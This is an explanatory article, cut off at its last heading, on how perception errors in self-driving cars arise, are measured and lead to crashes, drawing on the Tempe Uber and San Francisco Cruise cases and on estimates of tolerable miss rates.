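# Perception errors as a limit on autonomous driving

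## What does perception do in a self-driving car, and what counts as an error?

Software steers, accelerates and brakes a self-driving car using data from the car's sensors. Perception is the part of that software that turns the sensor data into a description of the road and everything on it. Another part, the planner, uses that description to choose the car's path and speed. The planner's only other information about the car's surroundings is a stored map, so a wrong description can directly cause a driving error.

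*Computer Vision for Autonomous Vehicles* (Janai, Güney and colleagues, 2017) dates the first successful demonstrations of self-driving cars to the 1980s. It also describes a 1995 drive from Munich to Odense in Denmark by a team from the European PROMETHEUS project, at speeds up to 175 km/h and with about 95 percent of the driving autonomous. That percentage was remarkable for its time but would be far too low for a car with nobody at the wheel. Much of the difficulty since then has been in finding out which errors matter and how often they happen.

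### One street scene, from sensor to brake

Suppose a car is driving along a city street at 17 mph when a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van.

Cameras, lidar and radar can all detect a person, and *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) describes what each measures and what interferes with it. Cameras record fine detail and colour, but software has to estimate distance from the image. Glare, low sun, fog and raindrops on the lens spoil that image. Lidar sends out laser pulses and, in most designs, times their return, which gives precise three-dimensional positions for thousands of points. Fog, rain and snow scatter the pulses, dirt or ice on the sensor's window blocks them, and very absorptive surfaces return no echo. Radar sends out radio waves and uses their reflections to measure range, angle and speed. It works in the dark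 and in most bad weather, but reflections from surrounding surfaces can produce ghost targets. *ObsDriveBench* (2026) notes that radar also captures shapes only coarsely. Waymo (2026), which runs driverless taxis, uses all three sensors and relies on lidar and radar where a camera's view is inadequate.

In the street scene, a shoulder and a leg appear in the camera image beside the edge of the van, and the lidar picks up a handful of points where the road was empty a moment ago. The sensors pass on an image, a cloud of points and some radar returns, all of which are still raw data.

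Detection processes this data one frame at a time, where a frame is one image or one lidar sweep. It turns the shoulder, the leg and the points into one entry in a list, which records a box's size and position, the class "pedestrian" and usually a confidence score. Tracking links that entry to the entries in earlier and later frames, so that the list holds one person walking left at a certain speed instead of a series of unrelated boxes. Prediction extends her path a few seconds into the future. In Autoware, an open-source driving system, perception includes all three steps and sends the planner a set of objects with their class, shape and predicted paths. Other designs put prediction in a separate module.

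The planner compares the pedestrian's predicted path with the car's intended path, finds that they cross, and plans a trajectory in which the car brakes. The control stage then converts that trajectory into steering, throttle and brake commands. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) describes this chain as the classical design and contrasts it with newer models that learn the stages jointly.

*Li-ViP3D++* (2026) notes that the stages often exchange only a few descriptors, such as position, velocity and acceleration. Errors also build up from one stage to the next. If detection discards the shoulder and the leg as noise, the planner in this design can't recover them, because it doesn't receive the image.

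The description has to cover more than people and cars. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), by Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, lists lanes, speed limits, rights of way, traffic lights, cones, police activity, animals and a mattress that has fallen off a truck. It also lists occluders, which are objects that hide part of the road, such as the parked van. Before the pedestrian steps out, a correct description contains the van and an area behind it that no sensor can reach, but no pedestrian. Autoware keeps a separate grid map for such blind spots. Leaving out a person whom the van hides completely is therefore not a perception error, and the planner decides how fast to drive past the van.

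A similar scene occurred in Santa Monica, California, on January 23, 2026. According to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, a child ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near an elementary school and was struck by a Waymo car with no safety operator aboard. Waymo reported that the child had minor injuries. Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) states that the system detected the child as soon as the child began to emerge, and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. By that account, perception made no error, but the car still hit the child. The account is Waymo's own, and Waymo also used its own model to estimate that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. NHTSA opened an investigation.

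### The kinds of error

In a miss, or false negative, the car's list of detected objects omits something that is really there, such as a pedestrian in plain view. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) traces misses to models that generalise poorly, degraded sensor input and components that are out of sync. In a phantom, or false positive, the list includes an object that does not exist. For example, a radar reflection might register as an obstacle in an empty lane, making the car brake hard in front of a truck that is following too closely.

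Perception can also detect the pedestrian but get her position or speed wrong. No universal limit defines when a position error becomes dangerous, but *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving A Lightweight Monitoring Approach* (2021) treats an error of about one metre, which it equates with half the width of a lane, as typically leading to safety violations, because the software may then assign an object to the wrong lane. A large enough position error is both a miss and a phantom, since the software fails to list the pedestrian where she is and lists one somewhere else. An error in speed is harder to spot. If the software underestimates her walking speed, it can predict that she will still be at the kerb when she will be in front of the car.

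*A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein, 2021) gives the example of a pedestrian whom the software classifies as a cyclist. Even if the bounding box is in exactly the right place, a prediction that depends on the class will go wrong, because pedestrians can stop or turn within a step and cyclists cannot.

Late detection does not show up in a list of detected objects checked afterwards, because every object eventually appears on it. Causes include overloaded processors and slow data transmission. At 17 mph, a car covers 7.6 metres per second. With firm braking, at 8 metres per second squared, it stops in about 3.6 metres, but a half-second delay adds 3.8 metres before the brakes come on.

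Some objects flicker, meaning they enter the list, drop out and come back. Tracking exists partly to bridge such gaps, and Autoware has a component that uses the track to fill in when the detector's output fails. When nothing bridges the gap, the resulting delay can be longer than the gap. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) reports test runs in which the vehicle ahead vanished from perception for more than 0.4 seconds during highway following. When the vehicle reappeared, the controller treated it as a new object. Braking began 0.6 seconds late on average, and 27.3 percent of the runs ended in a collision.

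The last kind of error is failing to detect that perception is impaired. Sensors work badly in glare or dust, and a system that detects this can slow down or alert the driver. One that does not will continue at full speed with an incomplete list of detected objects. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) covers nine crashes, one of them fatal, of Tesla cars using Full Self-Driving, the company's camera-only system. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system did not detect the conditions that impaired its view, or gave no alert until immediately before impact. In some, it also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. According to Tesla's own analysis, a later update to the software that detects poor visibility might have affected three of the nine crashes. NHTSA has moved the case to an engineering analysis, a more advanced stage of investigation,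 but has not yet found a defect.

Most errors of all these kinds do no harm. *The missing link* (2021) observes that failing to detect a vehicle close to the car may be hazardous, while the same failure far away may be benign. *MTBF Model for AVs* (Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues, 2022) defines a perception error as safety-relevant if and only if it changes the planner's safety decision, so that the car makes an emergency manoeuvre it did not need or fails to make one that it did. A phantom two lanes away usually doesn't change that decision, but missing the pedestrian in front of the van does, and so does placing her much further away than she is. Oboril and colleagues therefore group misses with all errors of distance or speed that understate the danger, and phantoms with those that overstate it.

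### Counting errors

Researchers usually score a detector by its precision and recall. Suppose a recording contains 20 pedestrians and the detector reports 24, of which 18 are real. It has missed two pedestrians and reported six that weren't there. Its recall, the share of real pedestrians it found, is 18 out of 20, or 90 percent. Its precision, the share of its reports that were right, is 18 out of 24, or 75 percent.

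Precision and recall trade off against each other. Suppose an engineer raises the confidence required for the detector to report an object, and it now reports 16 pedestrians, 15 of them real. Precision rises to 94 percent and recall falls to 75 percent, though the detector and the street are the same. The standard metrics also require someone to decide in advance how closely a reported box must match the real person to count as a detection, as *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) points out. Neither score depends on whether the people the detector missed were sitting at a café or stepping off the kerb.

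Recall is a rate per object. Engineers also quote error rates per frame, per hour and per mile, and the same performance can sound far better or worse depending on the unit. For example, Oboril and colleagues ran PointPillars, an academic detector that uses only lidar, on 25,200 frames (1.4 hours) of recorded driving. Its recall was around 90 percent, so it missed about one object in ten. But only three of its misses, lasting a total of 17 frames, were both safety-relevant and liable to cause a severe crash. Even that count pessimistically assumes that the car was driving at the speed limit towards a stationary vehicle.

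That is one bad frame in about 1,500, so 99.93 percent of frames are free of such an error. It is also 12.1 bad frames per hour, or about two separate misses. (The paper mistakenly prints "12.1 errors/second", which is 3,600 times too high.) The rate per mile depends on the car's speed. At an average of 20 mph, the recording would cover 28 miles, with its three dangerous misses about nine miles apart. At 60 mph, they would be 28 miles apart. Nobody would put a detector like that in charge of a car, and Oboril and colleagues expect a real vehicle with several sensors to do much better. All these figures describe one piece of software on one set of recordings, but a reader who saw "99.93 percent" in one article and "two dangerous misses an hour" in another would probably not realize that.

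A rate per frame also does not show how errors cluster. If a detector misses an object in half of 1,000 frames, it may have missed it once for 500 consecutive frames or a hundred times for five frames each. As Oboril and colleagues point out, the rate per frame is 0.5 either way. At ten frames a second, the first case is a gap of 50 seconds and the second is a series of half-second gaps, some of which tracking could bridge. Clustering also means that successive frames are not independent chances to detect a pedestrian. Whatever hid her in one frame, such as a dark coat against a dark van, is probably still there in the next.

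### With and without a driver

The harm an error does also depends on whether a human is supervising the car. In driver assistance, a human must watch the system and take over when it goes wrong. Tesla's Full Self-Driving is driver assistance despite its name, to which the company now adds "Supervised". In driverless operation, as with the Waymo car in Santa Monica, no human in the car is responsible for driving. A miss by a driver assistance system causes a crash only if the human also fails to correct for it. The crash record of a supervised car therefore reflects both the software and the driver, and cannot be compared with a driverless car's record as if both measured perception.

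Perception errors also depend on where and when the car drives. Its operational design domain is the set of roads, areas, speeds and weather conditions its makers designed it for. Waymo's covers parts of certain cities and a growing number of freeways, and in February 2026 the company said its newest sensors would help it expand into places with extreme winter weather. An operator that keeps its cars off snowy roads will have fewer perception errors than one that does not, even with identical software, so an error rate measured in one domain is a poor guide to the rate in another.

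The claim that machine vision is not yet reliable enough for driving decisions comes from researchers who saw perception as the weakest part of the self-driving car. Janai and colleagues wrote in 2017 that fully autonomous driving in "arbitrarily complex environments" was still decades away, because it required artificial intelligence that copes with unpredictable situations and because most computer vision systems of the day "produce errors at a rate which is not acceptable for autonomous navigation". The sentence gives neither an acceptable rate nor its unit, and it concerns driving anywhere, not within a limited operational design domain. Five years later, Oboril and colleagues, some of them at the driving-technology company Mobileye, still expected perception to become the main source of error, provided that formal safety rules constrained the planner. Driverless fleets now carry passengers,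 and Waymo's alone had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, so the question is under which conditions the claim holds.

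## How does a perception error become a wrong driving decision?

A perception error that changes the planner's decision causes a crash only if no later safeguard, such as a separate emergency braking system or a human ready to brake, compensates for the mistake.

### Missing and late objects

If perception misses a stopped car, the planner chooses a path and speed as if the road were clear, so the ride feels normal. Perception usually detects the object before impact, because the object fills more of the image and returns more lidar points as the vehicle gets closer. But the late detection leaves less distance for braking.

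If a car travelling at 50 km/h (13.9 metres per second) detects a stationary object 30 metres ahead, starts braking 0.5 seconds later and decelerates at 8 metres per second squared, it stops with 11 metres to spare. The stopping distance is vt + v²/2a, where v is the speed, t the reaction time and a the deceleration. The car covers 6.9 metres before it starts to brake and 12.1 metres while braking, for a total of 19 metres.

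If perception reports the object one second later, the car covers another 13.9 metres at full speed, which leaves 9.2 metres for braking when it needs 12.1. Its speed at impact is √(v² − 2ad), where d is the distance left for braking, or about 24 km/h.

At this speed, the car covers the 11 spare metres in 0.8 seconds, so a shorter delay may make the stop harsher but does not cause a collision. With longer delays, the impact speed rises quickly. Increasing the delay from 1 second, as in the example, to 1.5 seconds raises the impact speed from 24 to 45 km/h.

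Some scenes leave much less room for delay. *A Step Towards Efficient Evaluation of Complex Perception Tasks in Simulation* (Sadeghi, Rogers and colleagues, 2021) uses a test in which a simulated car follows a fast vehicle until that vehicle cuts into the next lane and reveals a parked car. Because the parked car is hidden until then, the perception system has no earlier frames in which to detect it, and any delay reduces the already short distance left for braking.

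### Lost history and wrong predictions

If the software fails to detect an object for long enough, it may delete the object's track. When it detects the object again, the new track has no motion history, so the software must wait for more frames, treat the object as stationary or guess its motion from its class.

*Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* also simulated stop-and-go traffic. Misses caused fewer collisions there than on the highway, probably in large part because the car was moving more slowly. A car that brakes 0.6 seconds late travels an extra 17 metres at 100 km/h, but only 2.5 metres at 15 km/h. Misses still brought the car within a metre of an obstacle in 34.6 percent of stop-and-go runs, compared with 2.3 percent when perception worked normally.

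A guess based on an object's class fails when the class is wrong, as in the Tempe crash described below, but a prediction can also go wrong when the class is right. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) describes a crash on March 23, 2023, in which one of the company's driverless taxis ran into the back of an articulated bus in San Francisco. The perception system had detected both sections of the bus as it pulled out from a stop. The rear section then hid the front one, and the software kept predicting that the front was moving forward and that the rear would follow. The bus was actually slowing down, and the car braked too late. Cruise changed the software within two days and recalled the version on all 300 affected vehicles.

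### Phantom braking

When a car brakes for an object that isn't there, the danger is a rear-end collision, because the driver behind sees a clear road and has no reason to expect the car to slow down.

The best-documented case is sudden braking in Tesla cars with driver assistance. In February 2022, NHTSA began investigating complaints that 2021 and 2022 Model 3 and Model Y cars braked suddenly with nothing in front of them. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), which closed the case on June 29, 2026, reports about 25,900 incidents among 695,000 cars. In a typical complaint, a car at highway speed slowed by 10 to 20 mph over one to three seconds, often in sunshine with shadows on the road. Tesla's data partly matched the company's switch in mid-2021 from radar and cameras to cameras alone. That would fit a camera system mistaking shadows for obstacles without radar as a check, but NHTSA did not establish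 this as the cause.

NHTSA identified no collisions. Drivers typically pressed the accelerator to override the braking, and the cars neither stopped nor left their lanes. Following distances also help explain why it found none. When a car loses 15 mph over two seconds, the vehicle behind gets about seven metres closer. At 70 mph, a driver two seconds behind has more than 60 metres, but a driver half a second behind has only 16. Tesla updated the software in early 2022, and reports fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026. The agency cited the low demonstrated hazard when it closed the case, but noted that this was not a finding that no defect existed.

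Phantom braking by heavy trucks may have done more harm. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) covers automatic emergency braking on an estimated 250,000 Daimler trucks. The agency reviewed 347 reports of possible false braking, including 24 that involved a crash, 13 an alleged injury and one a death. Daimler said that the vast majority of false activations were very brief and slowed the truck by about five mph. Trucks of the same models and years with a different braking system, Wabco's OnGuard, had significantly fewer claims, which suggests that the cause is the braking system rather than the roads or the drivers. NHTSA has moved the case to an engineering analysis.

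### Why most errors have no effect

Many perception errors involve objects that would never have been in the car's way. Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026) tested three detectors on two public driving datasets in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*. For each missed object, they calculated how hard the car would have had to brake to avoid it, and for each phantom object, how much speed the car would have lost needlessly. Between 65 and 93 percent of the errors fell below their thresholds for a critical error.

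Even the number of misses that call for hard braking overstates the danger, because the calculation left out lanes and road boundaries. BEVFusion, a detector that combines lidar and cameras, missed 3,865 cars at some point in one of the two collections. By the calculation, 919 of those misses would have called for braking at 4 metres per second squared or more. But about 90 percent of such critical misses across the detectors were off the self-driving car's path, typically by more than 20 metres. If that share holds for BEVFusion, about one miss in forty both called for hard braking and involved a car that was in the way.

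The matching rule also inflates the count of missed objects. Kaul and colleagues treat an object as missed if the nearest detection is more than two metres from its true position, but a planner that receives a detection 2.1 metres off may still brake for the object.

Other errors end soon enough for the car to respond safely. In the braking example, the car could lose the object for 0.8 seconds and still stop. In one recording, BEVFusion failed to detect a vehicle directly ahead for about 16 seconds, yet the hardest braking needed was a mild 2.4 metres per second squared, because both vehicles were slowing to a stop. But the recorded car presumably slowed because its driver had seen the vehicle ahead. A car relying on BEVFusion alone might have kept its speed, and it would then have needed to brake much harder. Recorded driving can make a serious miss look harmless because it can't show what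 a car would have done after its own mistake.

The effect of a phantom object also depends on how long it lasts. Another detector, AB3DMOT, reported one about 20 metres ahead for 19 seconds. The phantom never required more than gentle braking, but Kaul and colleagues estimated the total loss of speed at 26 km/h.

### Tempe, March 2018

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a test car from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car, a modified Volvo XC90, was driving itself at about 45 mph with a human operator at the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used the car's data to reconstruct the last seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

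| Seconds before impact | What the software classified her as | Where it predicted she would go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | No prediction; not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other (lidar) | Nowhere (static) |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating several times | Along the left lane and nowhere, alternating |
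| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Nowhere, but now partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Along the car's own lane, fully in its path |

The sensors detected Herzberg early enough for the car to stop. The car was more than 100 metres away at the first radar detection, and from 45 mph it could have stopped in about 30 metres once it was braking at the maximum its software allowed. But for more than four seconds the software predicted either that she would stay where she was or that she would travel along the next lane, and neither prediction required the planner to slow the car.

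The unsteady classification led to a wrong predicted path because the prediction software ignored an object's earlier positions each time its class changed. Herzberg's class changed so often that the software never built up a record of her walking steadily across the road. When it classified her as a vehicle or a bicycle for long enough to make a new prediction, it predicted that she would move with the traffic, and it treated anything in the class "other" as static. It also gave pedestrians no expected destination unless they were near a crosswalk. It could still have extrapolated a crossing from her speed if it had consistently classified her as a pedestrian, but it never classified her as one.

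At 1.5 seconds before impact, the planner generated a path around her to the right. At 1.2 seconds that path was no longer possible, and the software registered an emergency. It then delayed braking for one second. Uber had built in this pause, which it called action suppression, because it feared that false alarms would cause extreme and unnecessary manoeuvres. During the pause, the software was supposed to check the hazard and look for another path, or the operator was supposed to take over. The system did not alert the operator when the pause began.

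After the pause, the software could brake hard only if that would prevent the crash altogether. It was too late for that, so the software sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

Even without the pause, the car could not have stopped in time. At 1.2 seconds before impact, it had about 22 metres left and needed about 27 to stop at 7 metres per second squared, the hardest braking the software allowed. Braking that hard immediately would still have cut the impact speed to about 17 mph. But Uber had also limited how quickly the braking could build up, so without the pause the car would still have hit her at about 35 mph.

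The probable cause, according to NTSB, was not perception but the operator's failure to monitor the road while visually distracted by her phone. She looked down 23 times in the last three minutes, and for five of the last six seconds. NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. Uber had also disabled Volvo's collision warning and emergency braking whenever its own software was driving, partly because the two sets of radars could interfere with each other. NTSB's list of contributing factors included Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor oversight of its operators, Arizona's weak supervision of testing, and Herzberg's crossing while impaired by drugs.

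Uber later changed the software so that an object keeps its history when its class changes. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* says that when Uber replayed the crash data through a version from September 2018, the software classified Herzberg correctly 88 metres away, 4.5 seconds before the original impact, and would have started braking more than four seconds before impact. This is Uber's own result, and it does not isolate the effect of keeping the history because the new version contained other changes. It does indicate that the original sensor data contained enough information to avoid the crash. Uber also removed the one-second pause and reported no increase in false alarms, although it was by then testing at no more than 25 mph.

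### San Francisco, October 2023

In the Cruise crash, the most damaging error came after the impact. Cruise (2024) published an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines the timelines from both. Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, warns readers to assume that the two reports present Cruise as favourably as possible, since the company commissioned them while trying to regain regulators' trust.

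On the night of October 2, 2023, a driverless Cruise car and a human-driven Nissan pulled away side by side from a traffic light. A pedestrian was crossing on the far side of the junction against the signal. She walked through the Cruise car's lane, then stopped in the Nissan's because oncoming traffic blocked her way. Cruise's software predicted paths for her and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision, but it did not account for the possibility that they would collide. The Nissan struck her at 21.7 mph and threw her towards the Cruise car's lane.

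The Cruise car's perception system had tracked the pedestrian for more than 35 seconds. About a second after the Nissan hit her, the system stopped tracking her, and from then on it classified her only intermittently. She entered the Cruise car's lane 21.5 feet ahead of it, and Exponent found that braking at that moment would have avoided hitting her. The software commanded braking half a second later, in response to an unidentified obstacle. The car had barely slowed when it hit her at 18.6 mph, and its left front wheel ran over her.

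The software then recorded a side impact, although the front bumper had hit her. It relied on tracking data from just before the collision, when only her raised leg was visible to the lidar sensors, according to a finding by Exponent quoted in The Autopian's *Internal report shows Cruise didn't think its robotaxi dragging a pedestrian*. A wide-angle camera on the left side of the car showed her feet and lower legs throughout, but the software only briefly detected them and never classified them.

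The car stopped for about a twentieth of a second and then began to pull over. This was its fallback when it could no longer drive normally. An error in its map also contributed to the decision to move. The car dragged the pedestrian about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. It stopped only because her body held back a wheel and the software registered the wheel's slip as a fault. Without that fault, it might have dragged her up to 100 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

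Pulling over after a minor side impact clears the road for other traffic, but it was the worst available choice with a person under the car. The rule gave the software no time to determine which situation it was in. Cruise's remote staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but by then it was already moving. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) argues that the company could have prevented the dragging by making the car wait for their confirmation or by keeping a safety driver on board. Exponent conceded that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and investigated before driving on.

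Cruise recalled the collision-detection software on 950 vehicles. In the company's description of the defect, quoted by NHTSA, the car might try to pull over when it should remain stationary, including after hitting a pedestrian low on the ground. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, in part because the state's regulator said the company had not disclosed that one of its cars had dragged a pedestrian.

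### What else has to fail

A perception error usually becomes a crash only when the planner, the system's design or a human supervisor fails to compensate for it. In Tempe, a prediction rule that kept Herzberg's tracking history, or an operator who was watching the road, could have prevented her death without a better detector. In San Francisco, the software misclassified the impact, but a short wait before moving again would still have prevented the dragging. Tesla's phantom braking did little harm because drivers pressed the accelerator.

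*Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) sorted the collisions of several end-to-end planners, which are models that learn perception and planning together. Undetected objects accounted for 10.6 to 20.7 percent of the collisions, and detected objects for 71 to 85 percent. But an object counted as detected if the model placed it within two metres of its true position with a confidence of at least 0.2. The model could still have badly misjudged the object's speed or direction, so the collisions with detected objects were not necessarily failures of planning alone.

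Perception still matters. In both crashes, the later failures caused harm because the software had lost track of what a person was doing or where she was. A better planner can allow for an uncertain class or a track that has just disappeared, but it cannot respond to an object that perception never reports. Something else must then catch the error, and a driverless car has fewer safeguards. The Tesla drivers could override the car at once when it reacted to a phantom object. The Cruise car had nobody on board, and the staff who could see its video were in Arizona.

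## How rare must dangerous perception errors be?

Engineers usually set the limit on perception errors at the rate that would make a car crash as often as human drivers do. That rate depends mostly on how often an error leads to a crash, which is hard to measure.

### From deaths per hour to misses per decision

Lala (2021), in *Autonomous Vehicles*, a set of slides for an international working group on dependable computing, starts from the US death rate in 2020. He puts it at 5.5 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of driving, or one death every 1.8 million hours. He then estimates how many safety-critical decisions perception makes in an hour, such as whether something in the road is a plastic bag or a person. He assumes ten an hour on a highway in daylight, and 100 an hour in city traffic, at night or in bad weather. If every miss kills someone, the car is as safe as a human driver when

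misses per decision = deaths per hour ÷ decisions per hour

This comes to 5.5 × 10⁻⁸ in easy conditions (one miss in 18 million decisions) and 5.5 × 10⁻⁹ in hard ones (one in 180 million). According to Lala, machine-learning engineers at the time considered a miss rate between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000 excellent. To meet the limits, the better of those rates would have to improve 1,800-fold for easy conditions, and the worse one 180,000-fold for hard conditions.

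The assumption that every miss is fatal is far too pessimistic. Most of the errors Kaul and colleagues examined fell below their thresholds for a critical error, and even a critical error is usually far from fatal. If one miss in 1,000 were fatal, Lala's limits would loosen to one miss in 18,000 decisions on the highway and one in 180,000 in the city. The highway figure is less than twice as strict as the better rate that Lala called excellent. But nobody has measured the true fraction of fatal misses, and it must vary with speed and what the car missed.

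The number of decisions is just as uncertain. Lala himself suspects that difficult driving involves a critical decision every few seconds. In *Modelling road hazards and the effect on AV safety of hazardous failures*, Popov, Buerkle and colleagues (2022) found an average gap of 18 seconds between hazards on German motorways, or about 200 an hour, 20 times Lala's figure for highways. They counted a hazard whenever a car would reach the vehicle ahead within five seconds if the car sped up and the vehicle ahead braked moderately. Most such moments pass without harm, so anyone who counts more decisions must also assume that a smaller share of the missed ones are fatal, which partly offsets the higher count.

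Lala's calculation also assumes that perception has only one chance to get each decision right. A detector running at ten frames a second has ten chances each second to find the same pedestrian. If misses were independent, even a mediocre detector that missed her in 10 percent of frames would miss her in all ten only once in ten billion tries, which would meet Lala's limit.

Real misses are not independent. Berk, Kroll and colleagues (2017) note in *Bayesian Test Design for Reliability Assessments of Safety-Relevant Environment Sensors* that an error in a single measurement cycle typically does no harm, because driver assistance reacts only to information that stays consistent over several cycles. But a low sun, a gust of rain or an object that reflects poorly can cause errors in many cycles in a row. If such a cause hides the pedestrian for the whole approach in one of every 10,000 encounters,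 extra frames can't bring the miss rate below one in 10,000.

### How often human drivers fail to see

Lala also assumes that failed human perception causes every road death. He notes that if it causes only some of them, machine perception has to meet an even stricter limit.

NHTSA's *Critical Reasons for Crashes Investigated in the National Motor Vehicle Crash Causation* (2015) summarises a survey of 5,470 US crashes between 2005 and 2007. Of the critical reasons investigators attributed to drivers, about 41 percent were recognition errors, which include inattention, distraction and not looking properly. Another 34 percent were decision errors, such as driving too fast, and about 10 percent were errors in controlling the car.

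The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research group, counted more narrowly in *Self-driving vehicles could struggle to eliminate most crashes* (2020). Its researchers attributed 24 percent of crashes to sensing and perceiving errors alone and another 10 percent to incapacitated drivers, as AASHTO Journal's *Study* reports.

If perception accounts for 24 to 41 percent of deaths, Lala's limit for easy conditions falls from 5.5 × 10⁻⁸ to between 1.3 and 2.3 × 10⁻⁸ misses per decision. The limit becomes at most about four times stricter, a small change compared with the uncertainty about how many misses are fatal. Both studies cover crashes in general, and perception may cause a different share of deaths.

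This correction, which makes the limit stricter, is right if machine perception has to be as good as human perception. If only the car's total death rate has to match that of human drivers, perception errors can cause more deaths than human inattention does, as long as the car avoids the deaths that drunk or speeding drivers cause today. But IIHS concluded that identifying hazards better than people do would not by itself prevent most crashes, so a driverless car would also have to choose safer speeds and distances than people often do.

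Human and machine errors also differ in kind. Many human recognition errors happen because the driver is looking elsewhere. A driverless car doesn't get distracted, but it can record a person clearly and still classify her as something else, as Uber's car did in Tempe.

### From misses per hour to collisions

Oboril and colleagues estimate from traffic data how often a dangerous miss would cause a collision. They call errors that overstate the danger Type I and errors that understate it Type II. They call a safety-relevant error severe if it can cause a collision with severe or fatal injuries, which they define as one where the two vehicles' speeds differ by more than 30 km/h.

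A severe error still needs the wrong moment to do harm. If the car fails to detect a vehicle that is pulling away from it, nothing happens. Oboril and colleagues call a traffic situation potentially dangerous if and only if a perception error in it will cause a collision. The collision rate λ is then

λ = λ₁p₁ + λ₂p₂

where λ₁ and λ₂ are the hourly rates of Type I and Type II errors, and p₁ and p₂ are the shares of driving time spent in situations where each type is dangerous. The mean time between failures (MTBF), here the average number of driving hours between two collisions, is 1/λ.

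For motorway driving, Oboril and colleagues drop the first term, which covers phantoms, because a phantom that triggers a full second of emergency braking at 130 km/h causes a severe collision only if the vehicle behind is less than 20 metres away. They also treat errors in distance and speed as negligible, which leaves only misses.

They took the share of time in dangerous situations from HighD, a set of drone recordings of traffic on German motorways. They counted a situation as dangerous if the vehicle ahead was braking, or if the car behind was close enough to reach it within five seconds. They worked out the share separately for three speed ranges:

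| Speed | Share of driving time | Share of that time in dangerous situations | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80–100 km/h | 0.234 | 0.308 | 0.072 |
| 100–130 km/h | 0.640 | 0.176 | 0.113 |
| 130–180 km/h | 0.126 | 0.115 | 0.014 |
| Total | 1.000 | | 0.199 |

About one severe miss in five would therefore cause a collision. (The paper also gives the total as 0.176, but that is the figure for the middle speed range, and the paper's error limits match 0.199.)

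Oboril and colleagues based their human baseline on German motorway statistics for 2019, with 19,980 accidents causing severe or fatal injuries over 252.8 billion kilometres. At an average of 100 km/h, that is one such accident about every 130,000 hours. They consider 10 to 100 times better than a human a good target, which they round to an MTBF of 10⁶ or 10⁷ hours. For an MTBF of 10⁶ hours, the tolerable rate of severe misses is 10⁻⁶ ÷ 0.199, or 5 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. That is one severe miss in 200,000 hours, or about 550 years for someone who drives an hour a day. A car only as safe as a human could have one every 26,000 hours.

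Lala's limit, multiplied by his number of decisions per hour, allows 5.5 × 10⁻⁷ misses per hour in any conditions. Oboril and colleagues would allow about 70 times as many for a car that is as safe as a human. Two differences account for the whole gap. Oboril and colleagues start from severe accidents on German motorways, which are about 14 times as frequent per hour as the deaths on US roads that Lala starts from. They also expect one severe miss in five, rather than every miss, to cause a collision.

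Their formula assumes that perception errors are no more common in dangerous situations than at other times. This is doubtful because heavy rain, for example, can both make traffic more dangerous and blind the sensors. But even if every severe miss occurred in a dangerous situation, there would be only five times as many collisions as under this assumption.

### One detector against the limit

Oboril and colleagues then applied the model to PointPillars, the lidar detector with 12.1 bad frames per hour. Multiplying that rate by 0.199 gives 2.4 collisions per hour, or about one every 0.4 hours. The rate of bad frames is about 2.4 million times the limit for an MTBF of 10⁶ hours.

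That calculation treats every bad frame as a separate miss. Counting the detector's three separate misses instead gives 2.1 misses per hour and a collision every 2.3 hours. That collision rate is still more than 400,000 times the limit. Because this estimate is based on only three misses, the true rate could easily be several times higher or lower.

Oboril and colleagues also made deliberately pessimistic assumptions about speeds in the test, because the recordings lacked detailed speed data. They combined motorway traffic data with perception recordings from other roads because they found no large enough public set of motorway perception recordings. They chose PointPillars only to demonstrate the method.

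The limit of 5 × 10⁻⁶ depends on HighD but not on PointPillars. Oboril and colleagues found that the distribution of speeds changed considerably with every recording they added, so HighD does not yet represent German motorway driving well. HighD also records human drivers, and a driverless car that keeps longer distances than they do would spend less time in dangerous situations and could tolerate more misses.

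Proving that a car meets such a limit takes a lot of driving. In *NVIDIA Halos Safety Evaluation Framework*, Topan, Anand and colleagues use a common statistical rule. To show with 95 percent confidence that an error happens no more than once in a given number of hours, a company needs about three times that many hours without one. Showing that a severe miss happens no more than once in 200,000 hours would therefore take about 600,000 hours without a severe miss. Proving an MTBF of 10⁶ hours directly from collisions would take about three million collision-free hours.

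### Why some studies find a large tolerance for error

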